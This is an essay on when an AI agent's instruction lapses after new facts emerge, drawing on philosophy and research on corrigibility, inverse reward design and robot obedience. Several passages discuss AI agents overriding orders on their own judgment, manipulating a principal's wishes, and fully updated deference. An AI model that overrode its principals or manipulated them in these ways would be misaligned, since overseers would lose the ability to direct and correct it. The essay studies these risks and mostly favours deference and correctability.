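Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate these moments for AI agents. In their example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for a dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces works that will cut off the district's power from 19:50, so a choice that was right when the assistant made it is wrong by dinner time. Merimi and colleagues record six points in time for each decision, including when the model decides, the last moment at which it can revise the decision, and when someone carries it out. In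 the version with a deposit, the umbrella order has two revision deadlines, Monday for $3,500 and Friday for $500.

They also show how little a careful check at the outset can guarantee. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is at most e^(−λΔ), where Δ is the time between deciding and acting. For a rate of 0.02 per day and a gap of ten days, this upper bound is about 82%. Even if an owner confirmed the fact just before leaving, there would still be about an 18% chance that it had changed by the time the agent acted.

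It also matters when the news takes effect. Merimi and colleagues gave several models only the news related to each decision, and some of them dropped choices that were still sound. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B dropped every choice when the disruption would be over before the activity began. Qwen3-8B dropped 94% of choices when the disruption would start only after the activity had ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every choice in both cases. An umbrella agent could make the same mistake on hearing that the festival field is under water, if the field will be dry a week before the festival. So the agent should imagine the owner choosing on Friday but looking ahead to the day she would sell the umbrellas.

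### Which instruction counts as the same

Suppose the festival is going ahead, but the agent finds another supplier that sells the same umbrellas for $7.90. If the owner had known, she would have named that supplier and saved $50. Her words would have been different, but hardly anyone would say the order had lapsed.

Requiring the same words is therefore too strict. Different wording isn't good evidence that a fact mattered. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had a language model play the supervisor of a coding agent and write the next instruction. When they gave the model a fact it couldn't have got from the agent's reports, the instruction changed 18.9 percentage points more often than when they gave it a fact it already had. But they found only limited evidence that the new instructions used the added fact.

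The same words can also come to require a different act. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the line "Use print() for progress messages" in a file of notes for coding agents. The line reads as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the programmers later change how the code reports progress, a writer who knew that would write a different line. If the file had instead said "report progress the way the rest of the code does", the writer could leave the line unchanged, but the agent would have to report progress differently.

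A looser standard is whether the owner would have given an instruction that still includes what the agent is about to do. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose users revise their goals, makes a similar distinction. Restating a requirement doesn't count as a change, and a real change should revise some requirement while preserving the underlying task. Small differences in wording can still matter, since "fewer than two" and "at most two" are different limits. The cheaper supplier changes the price, but the task is still to get 500 umbrellas on Friday.

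A stickler could object that an order to buy at $7.90 doesn't include buying at $8. That is true if the agent describes its act as "paying this supplier $8 each", and false if it describes the act as "buying 500 umbrellas for about $4,000". The agent should describe the act in the terms that would matter to the owner in deciding whether it should go ahead. For most owners, a saving of just over 1% wouldn't be among them. (A cheaper supplier may still be a good reason to switch, if the agent has the discretion to do so.)

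The loosest standard is whether the owner would object. Suppose the neighbour agreed to water the garden and then it began to pour. An owner who knew about the rain would not have asked for watering, but she probably wouldn't mind if the neighbour did it anyway. Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that requires the agent to deal with doubtful claims before the user loses the chance to object. An owner without a phone signal can't object, so the agent can't infer anything from her silence and has to imagine her reaction.

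| What the agent learns | Same words | Still includes the act | No objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier charges $7.90 | Lapsed | Stands | Stands |
| It has rained on the garden since Tuesday | Lapsed | Lapsed | Stands |
| The festival, the owner's only reason for buying, is off | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed |

An instruction both requires and permits an act, and the requirement can end before the permission does. In the garden case, the neighbour no longer has to water the beds but does nothing wrong by watering them. The best test of whether the agent still has to act is whether the instruction would still include the act. Whether the owner would object is a better guide to whether the agent may act. With $4,000 at stake, the two tests will usually give the same answer, because an owner who would not have spent the money will mind if someone else spends it for her.

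### When learning the answer seems to cancel the question

Suppose the owner also told the agent to find out whether the festival is on and to have a report ready for her return. On Wednesday the agent learns that it is off. If the owner had known that, she would never have asked. According to the test, the instruction lapsed as soon as the agent found the answer, so the agent can skip the report. Yet the owner will come home not knowing whether the festival is on, and she will want to read the report.

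Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, described it and found it in the work of philosophers including Roderick Chisholm and Gilbert Harman, and in John Rawls's definition of "good". In the version relevant here, someone defines a thing by what would happen under a certain condition, but overlooks that the condition would itself change the result. The test defines a live instruction as one the owner would have given if informed, but informing her removes the ignorance that was her reason for giving it.

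Hyun (2015) discusses a close parallel in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*. Mr. Thirsty wants gin and believes his glass contains it, but the glass is full of petrol. He has a good reason to find out what is in the glass. If he talked to an adviser who knew everything relevant, he would no longer want to find out, because the adviser would have told him. A theory on which people have only the reasons that would move them after such a talk wrongly implies that he has no reason to check.

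Kate Manne, whose theory Hyun is criticising, suggests ending the conversation sooner. The adviser tells Mr. Thirsty that the stuff in the glass isn't what he thinks, offers to tell him what it is, and stops there. He then does want to find out. The umbrella agent could likewise imagine telling the owner "I now know whether the festival is on" without giving her the answer. She would still want her report.

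Hyun accepts that this works for Mr. Thirsty but argues that it fails when any conversation would remove the reason. In his example, Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend, but even a short talk with an adviser would satisfy her wish for company, so she would no longer want to call. The same problem can arise with instructions. If the owner said "keep all shop news from me until I'm back", even the briefest imagined update would give her some shop news, and she might then ask for the rest, although her instruction clearly still applies.

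Another fix is to change whom the informed owner is choosing for. Robertson traces this idea through the philosophy of well-being. On one reading of Henry Sidgwick, a person's good is whatever that person would want if fully informed. But a fully informed person would never want more information, even though information can be good for people who lack it. Peter Railton avoided this problem by considering what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. David Sobel applies the same idea to a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want again. Someone who has tried it has no reason to eat it again, but would still recommend it to a self who hadn't tried it.

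Under this repair, the informed owner decides what the agent should do for the actual owner, who is away and doesn't know about the festival. The informed owner would want the agent to write the report but not to pass on the shop news, since the actual owner is still enjoying her peace and quiet.

Philosophers disagree about whether this move is legitimate in a theory of reasons. Michael Smith contrasts an "example model", on which people have reason to do what they would be moved to do if rational, with an "advice model", on which they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) argues that the example model can meet Smith's criticisms, and that appealing to advice gives up the link between reasons and motivation that both sides wanted to explain. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert) replies that the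 adviser's recommendations depend so heavily on the actual person's psychology that the link survives. The umbrella agent doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can work out what to do for the owner without a theory of what gives her a reason.

### A repaired test

With these choices made, the test becomes:

To apply the test, the agent imagines the principal in the present, with the aims she had when she gave the instruction. She knows everything she knew then, plus the particular facts that the agent knows and she did not. Whatever the agent has already done and cannot undo stays done, and the rest of her situation is unchanged. The agent then asks whether this imagined principal would give an instruction that includes what it is about to do, if she were choosing for her actual self, who is still out of reach and still lacks those facts.

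It is a lot longer than the original, though most orders will need only part of it. It also still gives some wrong answers.

News can be so overwhelming that the principal would stop caring about the instruction. Suppose the agent learns that the owner's brother has died. If she knew, she might not care about umbrellas and might tell the agent to leave her alone. But if the hotel is waiting for the umbrellas, the order should still go ahead. Hyun describes a similar case, Mrs. Prideful, who becomes too depressed to want anything once she meets someone far more rational than she is, but who still has a reason to eat when she is hungry. The agent could leave the death out of the test because it has no bearing on umbrellas. But then the agent has to judge which facts are relevant before it applies the test, and the test was meant in large part to supply that judgement.

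The test also mishandles precommitments, which are instructions meant to bind even if the person who gave them later wishes otherwise. The owner might have said, "Place the order on Friday whatever you hear about the festival, and don't let me talk you out of it." If she had known the festival would be cancelled, she might well not have ordered. But she had already considered such news and told the agent to ignore it. An agent should therefore check whether the instruction covers the new fact before asking what the principal would have said had she known it.

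Finally, some instructions are useful only if someone carries them out every time. An owner who suspects her staff of stealing might tell the agent to count the till every night. One evening the agent knows from the camera and the sales records that nothing is missing. If the owner knew this too and considered only that evening, she might well let the agent skip the count. But the same reasoning would excuse the agent on every other evening when it was sure of the total, and the staff would soon notice the skipped counts.

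## How the test differs from inferring what the principal wants now

In the repaired test, the imagined owner learns the news but keeps the aims she had when she gave the order. In current-preference inference, the agent instead tries to work out what the real owner wants on Friday, whatever she wanted when she left, and does that. The two methods often lead to the same act, but they can differ when the owner's values have changed, and also when nothing has changed.

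### One verdict or a ranking

Both methods use the facts as the agent now knows them. An agent applying the test combines those facts with what the owner valued when she gave the order, and works out whether an owner with those values who knew those facts would give an order that includes the purchase. An agent using current-preference inference combines the facts with what she values on Friday, and scores every action open to it.

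The test gives a yes or no answer about a single order. If the answer is no, the agent knows that the order has lapsed but not what to do instead. Inferring current preferences produces a ranking of options, such as 500 umbrellas, 150 umbrellas, a crate of sun hats or nothing. An agent that trusts its ranking chooses the top option and uses the order only as evidence of what the owner likes.

The test can overturn an order only when there is news, whereas inferring current preferences can overturn any order at any time. Suppose there is no news by Friday. The imagined owner knows what the real owner knew when he gave the order, so the order stands even if it was unwise. An agent that infers the owner's current preferences might still decide that 500 is too many, because shopkeepers sometimes misjudge quantities and this one presumably wants to make money.

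The two methods also need different evidence. For the test, the agent needs to know what the owner was trying to achieve when she gave the instruction, which it might learn from last year's orders or her emails to the hotel. This evidence can still be valid even if it is old. For current-preference inference, the agent also needs to know whether she has changed her mind since, and an owner without a phone signal gives very few clues. Usually the agent's best guess about v₁ will be v₀, and the main remaining difference is that the test produces a verdict while current-preference inference produces a ranking.

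### Changed facts and changed values

Occasionally the agent has a clue to what the principal wants now. Suppose the owner of the café next door shows the agent a postcard from the shop owner, who has spent two days picking litter off a beach and writes that she now objects to plastic goods. The umbrellas have plastic handles, but she doesn't mention the order.

| | Her values are the same | Her values have changed |
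|---|---|---|
| The facts are the same | Nothing has happened since she left. Test: the order stands. Inference: buy, unless the agent thinks she misjudged the quantity. | She now objects to plastic goods. Test: at first sight, the order stands. Inference: don't buy. |
| The facts have changed | The festival, her only reason for buying, is off. Test: the order has lapsed. Inference: do whatever would now suit her best. | The festival is off, but she now wants to give umbrellas to people sleeping rough. Test: the order has lapsed. Inference: buy. |

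In the bottom right case, the owner's original reason for buying the umbrellas is gone, but a change in her values has given her a new reason. An agent that buys them is acting on her new wish rather than her old order.

The test can avoid a bad result in the top right case, where few owners would want an agent that had read the postcard to spend $4,000 on plastic handles. The owner's change of heart is something the agent knows and she didn't know when she gave the order, so the agent can include it in what the imagined owner learns. With her old aims, the imagined owner has nothing against plastic, but she can see that she will come home to 500 umbrellas she refuses to sell. She would probably call off the order for that reason alone.

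To take account of the owner's new values, the agent has to work out whether her earlier self would have deferred to them, but it doesn't have to adopt those values itself.

### Ulysses at the mast

Some people would stand by their original instruction despite what they want now. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him even if he begs. When he hears the song, he struggles and signals to them to untie him, but they tie him more tightly.

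At that moment, Ulysses clearly wants to be untied. A crew that followed his present wishes would free him, and he would die. If the crew apply the counterfactual-issuance test, they ask what they know now that he didn't know when he gave the order. They have learned only that the song works, which he expected, so he would have given the same order and it still applies.

An order like this is a precommitment. Ulysses's pleading only confirms that the moment he was preparing for has arrived, though it would normally be good evidence that he had changed his mind and that the crew should stop following the order.

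Even a precommitment can lapse. Suppose the crew notice that the mast has cracked and is about to go overboard. Ulysses was guarding against the song, not against bad carpentry, and he would not have had himself tied to that mast if he had known. The order to leave him there has lapsed. (A sensible crew would tie him to something else, but they would need more than the test to work that out.)

The test works better for Ulysses than it did for the owner who said "place the order on Friday whatever you hear about the festival." Ulysses already knew what was going to happen to him, so imagining him better informed doesn't change his instruction. Imagining the owner better informed can change hers, because she knew only that the festival might be cancelled.

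But most instructions aren't precommitments. If the agent treated "500 umbrellas, Friday, $8 each" as an order to ignore all second thoughts, it would hold people to whatever they happened to say first.

Precommitment raises a safety problem for AI systems. Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it lets its principal correct it, including by changing its goals or shutting it down, and helps with the correction. The post *why should corrigible agents favor the present* considers a "reverse agent", which gives its first command authority over every later one. The post rejects this design because the principal could never change course. It leaves open whether a command can bind a corrigible agent to ignore future commands, but allows for an agent that responds to corrections after a delay that is not extreme. By that reasoning, Ulysses's order seems acceptable because he gets his authority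 back once the ship is out of earshot, whereas an order to ignore him for the rest of his life would not be.

### Directives written before dementia

Unlike Ulysses, who recovers and can tell his crew whether they did the right thing, someone with advanced dementia will not recover, and may have left instructions for that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an advance directive as instructions people leave about their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide for themselves. *That was just your life* points to the hardest cases, in which a person's directive rules out treatment such as resuscitation, but the person later develops dementia and expresses a wish to be treated.

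Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She seemed very happy. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* recounts that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined Margo had signed a document while still competent. It directed doctors not to treat her, or even to kill her, if she developed Alzheimer's and then contracted another serious disease.

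Dworkin thought that such a directive keeps its authority. *Eudaimonia and well-being* notes that he believed a person with dementia is still the same person, so the directive is still about the person who wrote it. His main argument distinguishes people's experiential interests in having pleasant experiences from their critical interests in leading a life that is meaningful by their own standards. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* uses friendship to illustrate how these can conflict, since keeping up a friendship can be demanding and painful, but friends give meaning to our lives.

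Dworkin gave critical interests more weight, and *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains why he thought they survive dementia. Margo no longer has a sense of her life as a whole, so she can't judge what would make it go well by her own standards. But she still has critical interests, and her carers have to judge them as she did when she was competent.

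He also argued from autonomy. *The problem of value change* reports his point that we respect people's choices even when they are harmful to the chooser, as with smokers who understand the risks. Respect for choice must therefore rest on more than the good results of letting people choose. On his "integrity view", autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions.

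Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argues that carers should assess the patient's current interests. Dignity, privacy and bodily integrity matter a great deal to most competent adults, but they may make no difference to the well-being of someone with severe dementia. If doctors follow the directive anyway, they may seriously harm the patient for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

Dworkin relies on the patient's earlier values, as the test does. Dresser relies on her present interests, which is close to inferring what she wants now, though her interests and her wants may differ. But the test does not automatically support Dworkin's conclusion. Margo's doctors know that she is happy, which she may not have foreseen when she signed. If she signed because she feared years of misery, she would not have signed had she foreseen this, and the directive has lapsed. If she thought a life without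 her memories was not worth prolonging however pleasant it felt, her happiness makes no difference and the directive stands. The doctors need to know her reasons, and the form may not include them.

Neither philosopher offers much support for holding the shop owner to her old opinion of plastic. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to reconsider her life. The owner on the beach still has that ability and has just used it, so respecting her autonomy would seem to mean respecting her new view. Dresser's concern for the person who has to live with the result also favours the present owner, who will have to store 500 umbrellas.

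### When inferring preferences beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) made an early mathematical case for inferring preferences instead of simply obeying. In its model, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Both want the same result, but only the human knows how much each feature of the result matters. The value of an action *a* is θᵀφ(*a*), the sum of its features φ(*a*), each multiplied by the human's weight for that feature in θ.

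The human doesn't always order the best action. In the simple version that Milli and colleagues mostly analyse, the probability of ordering an action is proportional to e^(θᵀφ(*a*)/β). When β is close to zero, the human nearly always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are close to random. The robot treats each order as evidence about θ and chooses the action that looks best under its estimate.

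They measure the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra value it can expect from using its own judgement instead of following the order. A robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of θ never does worse, in expectation, than an obedient one, and it eventually does better if the human isn't perfectly rational. To gain anything, though, it has to disobey sometimes, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best. The robot can gain more by second-guessing a very error-prone human, but it also takes longer to learn from that human's orders.

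These results depend on the robot having a good model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots given irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots missing relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. A purchasing agent could easily be missing a relevant feature too. If its model includes prices and festival crowds but not promises to hotels, it will take a good order for a mistake as soon as the festival is cancelled.

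Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to notice the problem. It obeys its first several orders (ten in their simulation) while checking whether it would have chosen the same actions itself, treating each order as if it were the first it had received. It uses maximum likelihood estimation, picking the weights that make the observed order most probable. With the right features, a robot using this method should nearly always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

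The human's weights never change in the paper's model, so the paper doesn't show that an agent should prefer the principal's present values to her past ones. The human is also present at every step and knows the current situation, so bad orders come from poor choices rather than missing information. The best robot in this model always obeys a perfectly rational human, but a perfectly rational shop owner who hasn't heard about the festival can still leave an order that no longer makes sense.

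A later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, without sacrificing performance. The trade-off that Milli and colleagues found remains, because it concerns obeying individual orders. An agent might let its owner rewrite its goals at any time and still have to decide what to do about the umbrellas while she is away.

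### Following the principal's wishes at each moment

Some researchers think a corrigible agent should track what its principal wants at each moment. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an "act-based" agent, which follows its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent be easy to correct. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off simply because the overseer wants it to. In an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines AI systems that help people do whatever they want "at any given time".

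The best argument for this view is that it tolerates mistakes. An agent that pursues its own estimate of someone's long-term values may come into conflict with that person if the estimate is even slightly wrong, because it has a reason to resist correction. An act-based agent mainly has to get some easy predictions right, such as that people want the off button to work and don't want the agent to lie to them. If it does, they can correct its other mistakes as they go. The view also lets people change their minds without having planned to, as the owner did on the beach.

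But it is much easier to predict that the owner doesn't want to be lied to than to predict whether she still wants 500 umbrellas. Christiano acknowledges that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. The owner hasn't heard about the festival, so the agent still has to consider what she would want if she knew, which is again a counterfactual.

*why should corrigible agents favor the present* raises a more basic difficulty. Commands take time to communicate, so even one given 30 seconds ago came from a past principal, and an agent that obeyed only the present principal would never act. The post also warns against having the agent assume that the principal still endorses the command, because of a problem known as "fully updated deference". An agent that treats commands only as evidence of what the principal wants has no reason to listen once it has better evidence. In the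 extreme case, it might prefer examining the principal's brain to taking her orders.

That warning also applies to the counterfactual-issuance test, since the agent is guessing what the owner would have chosen. But a wrong guess can do less harm here, because the agent can use the test only when there is news, and only to decide whether an existing order still applies. It can't use the test to justify buying sun hats, however well it understands the owner.

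There are also good reasons to rely on the values behind the original instruction. Present wishes can be influenced, including by the agent. If the agent aims only to satisfy whatever the owner wants when she gets home, it may find it easier to talk her into liking what it bought than to buy what she would have liked. It can't change the aims she had last week, though it can misread them. Relying on those aims also lets her make plans that hold even if her mood briefly changes.

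The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the principal is silent. In the post's example, on Monday a principal asks for apples every week, then switches to oranges on Tuesday. Under either method, the agent should normally buy oranges because the principal has given a new instruction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) goes further and makes the principal's control the agent's central goal, including the principal's ability to understand, guide and modify the agent. If the shop owner finds a working phone on Thursday and tells the agent to buy the umbrellas, the agent should stop estimating what she wants and buy them.

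While the principal is silent, her earlier values seem the better starting point, because the agent has more evidence about them and less opportunity to tamper with them. If the agent learns that she has reconsidered, it should normally assume that her earlier self would defer to her new view, unless she told it not to.

### When a fact changes the values

So far it has been easy to tell a change in the facts from a change in values. In Milli and colleagues' formula, φ represents the facts about an action and θ represents the values. If the owner finds out that the handles are plastic, φ changes, whereas θ changes if she stops liking plastic.

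Now suppose she objects to plastic goods because she learned on the beach that plastic fragments kill seabirds. Say the profit from the umbrellas is worth 3 to her. She may always have put a weight of −5 on harming seabirds but believed that umbrella handles did them no harm. Or she may have put a weight of 0 on harming seabirds until what she saw on the beach changed it to −5. Either way, the order was worth 3 to her when she left and is worth −2 now, so she would have placed it then but would refuse it today.

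The test gives different answers in the two cases. If she already cared about seabirds when she gave the order, knowing the facts then would have lowered its value to −2, so the order has lapsed. If she didn't care about them yet, the same facts would have left its value at 3, so the order stands. The agent can't tell which case is true from the order and the postcard, because they are consistent with both. It would need to know how she behaved before the trip. For example, if she had stopped selling balloons after a customer told her that birds swallow them, she probably already cared about seabirds.

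Sometimes none of the owner's earlier concerns explains the change. She may have read about seabirds many times without much interest, then spent two days on the beach and come back with different priorities. The imagined owner won't care if the agent gives her only the facts, but if it also imagines her having spent those two days on the beach, it changes the values that the test was supposed to keep fixed.

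It helps to keep only her more basic aims fixed. She never wanted umbrellas for their own sake, so the agent can let her interest in them change with the facts while keeping, for example, her wish to run a shop she is proud of. If her new view of plastic follows from that wish and what she has learned, the agent can treat it as a response to the facts. If it doesn't, the agent must again ask whether her earlier self would have accepted the change, which may depend on how it came about. She might well defer to her later self if two days of clearing a beach had changed her mind, but not if a persuasive salesman had done so in an evening.

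## Estimating what the principal would have said

The umbrella agent can't ask the owner what she would have said, so it has to estimate the answer from what it knows about how she makes decisions. An issuance model is the agent's model of how a principal's aims, beliefs and circumstances lead her to give one instruction rather than another. It can be as simple as "She buys umbrellas when she expects a crowd or when the shelf is getting empty, and she likes round numbers."

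Such a model has to predict what the owner would order, which depends on more than what she wants. She might be delighted to own 500 umbrellas and still never have ordered them, because her storeroom was full or because she prefers to buy in small batches.

### Working back from the order

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a three-step method for answering counterfactual questions, which Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, apply to AI agents. It needs a causal model with room for hidden factors that nobody has observed. The steps are:

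1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors from what actually happened.
2. Intervention: change the fact in question.
3. Prediction: run the model again with the hidden factors still in place.

For the umbrella order, the agent infers the owner's reasons from her order, supposes she had known the festival was cancelled, and predicts what she would have ordered.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the agent considers two possible reasons for buying umbrellas, the festival and ordinary shop stock, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It thinks an owner buying for the festival would order 500 umbrellas with probability 0.40, and an owner buying stock would do so with probability 0.10, since few shops keep 500 umbrellas on the shelf. The probability that the owner is buying for the festival and orders 500 is then 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the probability that she is buying stock and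 orders 500 is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. After the agent receives the order, the probability that she was buying for the festival rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8.

Next the agent supposes that she knew about the cancellation, and keeps her trip, bookings and budget the same. An owner buying for the festival would now order 500 umbrellas with probability 0.02, perhaps because she thinks the crowds will come to town anyway. An owner buying stock doesn't care about the festival, so the probability that she would order them is still 0.10.

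It is tempting to finish by simulating the owner afresh, using the updated reasons and the new probabilities:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

That would make it almost certain that the order has lapsed. But the same calculation goes wrong with news that plainly doesn't matter, such as the supplier's new logo. The probabilities of ordering don't change, so the result is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34. The agent would conclude that the owner probably wouldn't have placed the order if she had known about the logo. Yet she did place the order, and the logo is irrelevant to that decision, so the result should be 1.

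The agent misuses the 0.10. An owner buying stock orders exactly 500 only one time in ten because the order also depends on things the agent can't see, such as how much room she has and whether she sold out last autumn. But this owner did order 500, so if she was buying stock, the hidden factors must have been ones that lead to 500. Simulating her afresh discards that information by drawing new hidden factors at random.

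### Keeping the owner the same

It helps to imagine 1,000 owners, half of them with each reason.

| | Buying for the festival | Buying stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Order 500 umbrellas without the news | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Would order 500 umbrellas knowing the news | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The real owner is one of the 250 who placed the order. The agent needs to know how many of those 250 would also have placed it knowing the news. To find out, it has to add an assumption, which is that the news never makes ordering more likely. In other words, nobody who would have passed on 500 umbrellas with the festival on would buy them because it is off. The 10 festival owners who would order despite the news must then be among the 200 who ordered without it, and the 50 stock owners are the same people in both rows. That gives

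0.8 × (10/200) + 0.2 × (50/50) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24

Only this second calculation answers the test, because it concerns the owner who gave the order, not a new owner with similar reasons. It also gives the right result for the logo, which changes nobody's order, so the answer stays at 1. Without the added assumption, the same figures would be consistent with any answer from 0 to 0.24. Whether 0.24 is low enough to cancel depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

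The assumption also gives the agent a shortcut. Dividing the total in the bottom row by the total above it gives 60/250, or 0.24 again. The agent could therefore get its answer from two ordinary predictions of how likely an owner like this was to order 500 umbrellas, one without the news and one with it. The assumption seems safe when the news is a cancelled festival, but it would be a poor one if the news were a forecast of three weeks of rain.

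Researchers who study language models make much the same distinction between the two calculations. A language model picks each word partly at random. One way to describe this is that it adds a random number to each candidate word's score and picks the word with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) explains that changing a model and running it again shows what the changed model tends to write. Finding out how a particular sentence would have come out requires inferring the random numbers behind the original and using them again. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to students' writing. It infers random numbers that fit a student's actual text, changes the target mark, and uses the same numbers to produce a better or worse version of that student's work, rather than just any text with that mark.

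These methods also need an assumption about the random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on "counterfactual stability", which means that if a model chose A over B when the odds were 0.6 to 0.4, and a change raises them to 0.7 to 0.3, it would still have chosen A. With only two options, ordering 500 umbrellas or not, this rule implies the assumption used above. The cancellation makes not ordering more likely, so an owner who wouldn't have ordered before it still wouldn't.

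The agent also has to carry over the meaning of the principal's choice rather than its literal form. In an example from Pona and colleagues, the player of a text game meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose the player had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A method that carries over the literal choice makes "2" more likely, although the player has just shown caution. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, and in their experiments this kept the counterfactual choices more consistent with the real ones. An umbrella agent could make the same mistake if the supplier started selling by the box of ten. The owner would have changed the number in her order from 500 to 50, and an agent that kept the 500 would buy 5,000 umbrellas.

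### Reading an objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses a closely related problem in robotics. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function, a formula that scores what a robot does. She expects the robot to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never thought about and her formula doesn't penalise. A robot that only maximises its score may drive straight in.

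Their solution is to have the robot treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. She presumably chose a formula that would lead to good behaviour in those situations. They express this as

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ e^(βV)

where w is what Alice really values, w̃ is the reward she wrote down, and M is the situation she had in mind. V is how good a robot's behaviour in M would be, judged by w, if the robot followed w̃. The larger β is, the better Alice is at writing rewards. (In the 2017 model of robot obedience described earlier, β worked the other way round.) The robot then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the reward to Alice's values:

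P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × e^(βV) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible each set of values was beforehand. Z(w) sums e^(βV) over all the rewards Alice could have written, so the robot also considers what she chose not to write.

Since Alice's practice map contained no lava, she would have written the same reward whether she loved lava or hated it. The robot can therefore infer that her reward carries no information about how she feels about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with a cautious planner, which chooses a route that does well even under the worst plausible guess about Alice's values.

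"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. Alice designed her reward for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. A robot using the method touched the lava much less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. This was still true when 50 raw sensor readings replaced the terrain labels, although the method did worse when Alice based her reward on the output of a classifier that had never seen lava. The paper acknowledges that the cautious planner also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. An umbrella agent with the same habit would cancel an order whenever anything unexpected happened.

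The formula P(w̃ | w, M) is a small issuance model. It gives the probability that someone with aims w, who believes she is in situation M, will ask for w̃. But the robot uses it only to infer Alice's values, and then plans with those. That is closer to current-preference inference, since it produces a ranking of routes without determining whether Alice's reward still applies.

An agent applying the test would use the same term twice. Write i for the owner's instruction, r for a possible reason, K for what she knew and K′ for what she knew plus the news. The agent first uses P(i | r, K) to infer her reasons from the order, and then uses it again with K′ in place of K. If the news never makes ordering more likely, the answer to the test is

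Σᵣ P(r | i, K) × P(i | r, K′) / P(i | r, K)

which with the umbrella numbers is 0.24. The division is what keeps the hidden factors the same, and without it the formula gives the 0.036 from simulating the owner afresh.

The umbrella order gives some information about the festival, unlike Alice's reward, which gave none about lava. An owner who expects a crowd is much more likely to order 500 umbrellas than one who doesn't.

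### More than one instruction

Two studies from 2018 extended the method in ways that matter for an agent that has worked with its principal before. One of them, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), let people write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of a single reward for all of them. The program treated each reward, in the context of its environment, as evidence about the same underlying aims, and multiplied the probabilities. Across user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people finished 51.4% faster on average than when they wrote a single reward, and the results lost 69.8% less value in new environments.

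A purchasing agent could treat last year's orders in the same way. Suppose the owner also ordered 500 umbrellas last year, when the festival went ahead. If she had the same reason in both years and the orders were otherwise independent, last year's order raises the probability of the festival from 0.8 to about 0.94, and the answer to the test falls from 0.24 to about 0.11. But if she copied last year's order out of habit, the agent has counted the same evidence twice.

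*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how a single instruction can leave out a preference. Alice trains an assistant to book flights, and adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She would also pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to include this because none of the assistant's mistakes involved an overnight flight. Her reward shows that she dislikes layovers but doesn't indicate whether she minds flying overnight. The paper's method therefore asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight, and learns from her answer. In simulations with short questions like this, it did better on new problems than the 2017 method after as few as five questions. The shop owner can't be reached now, but an agent could have asked her before she left whether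 she would still want the umbrellas if there were no festival.

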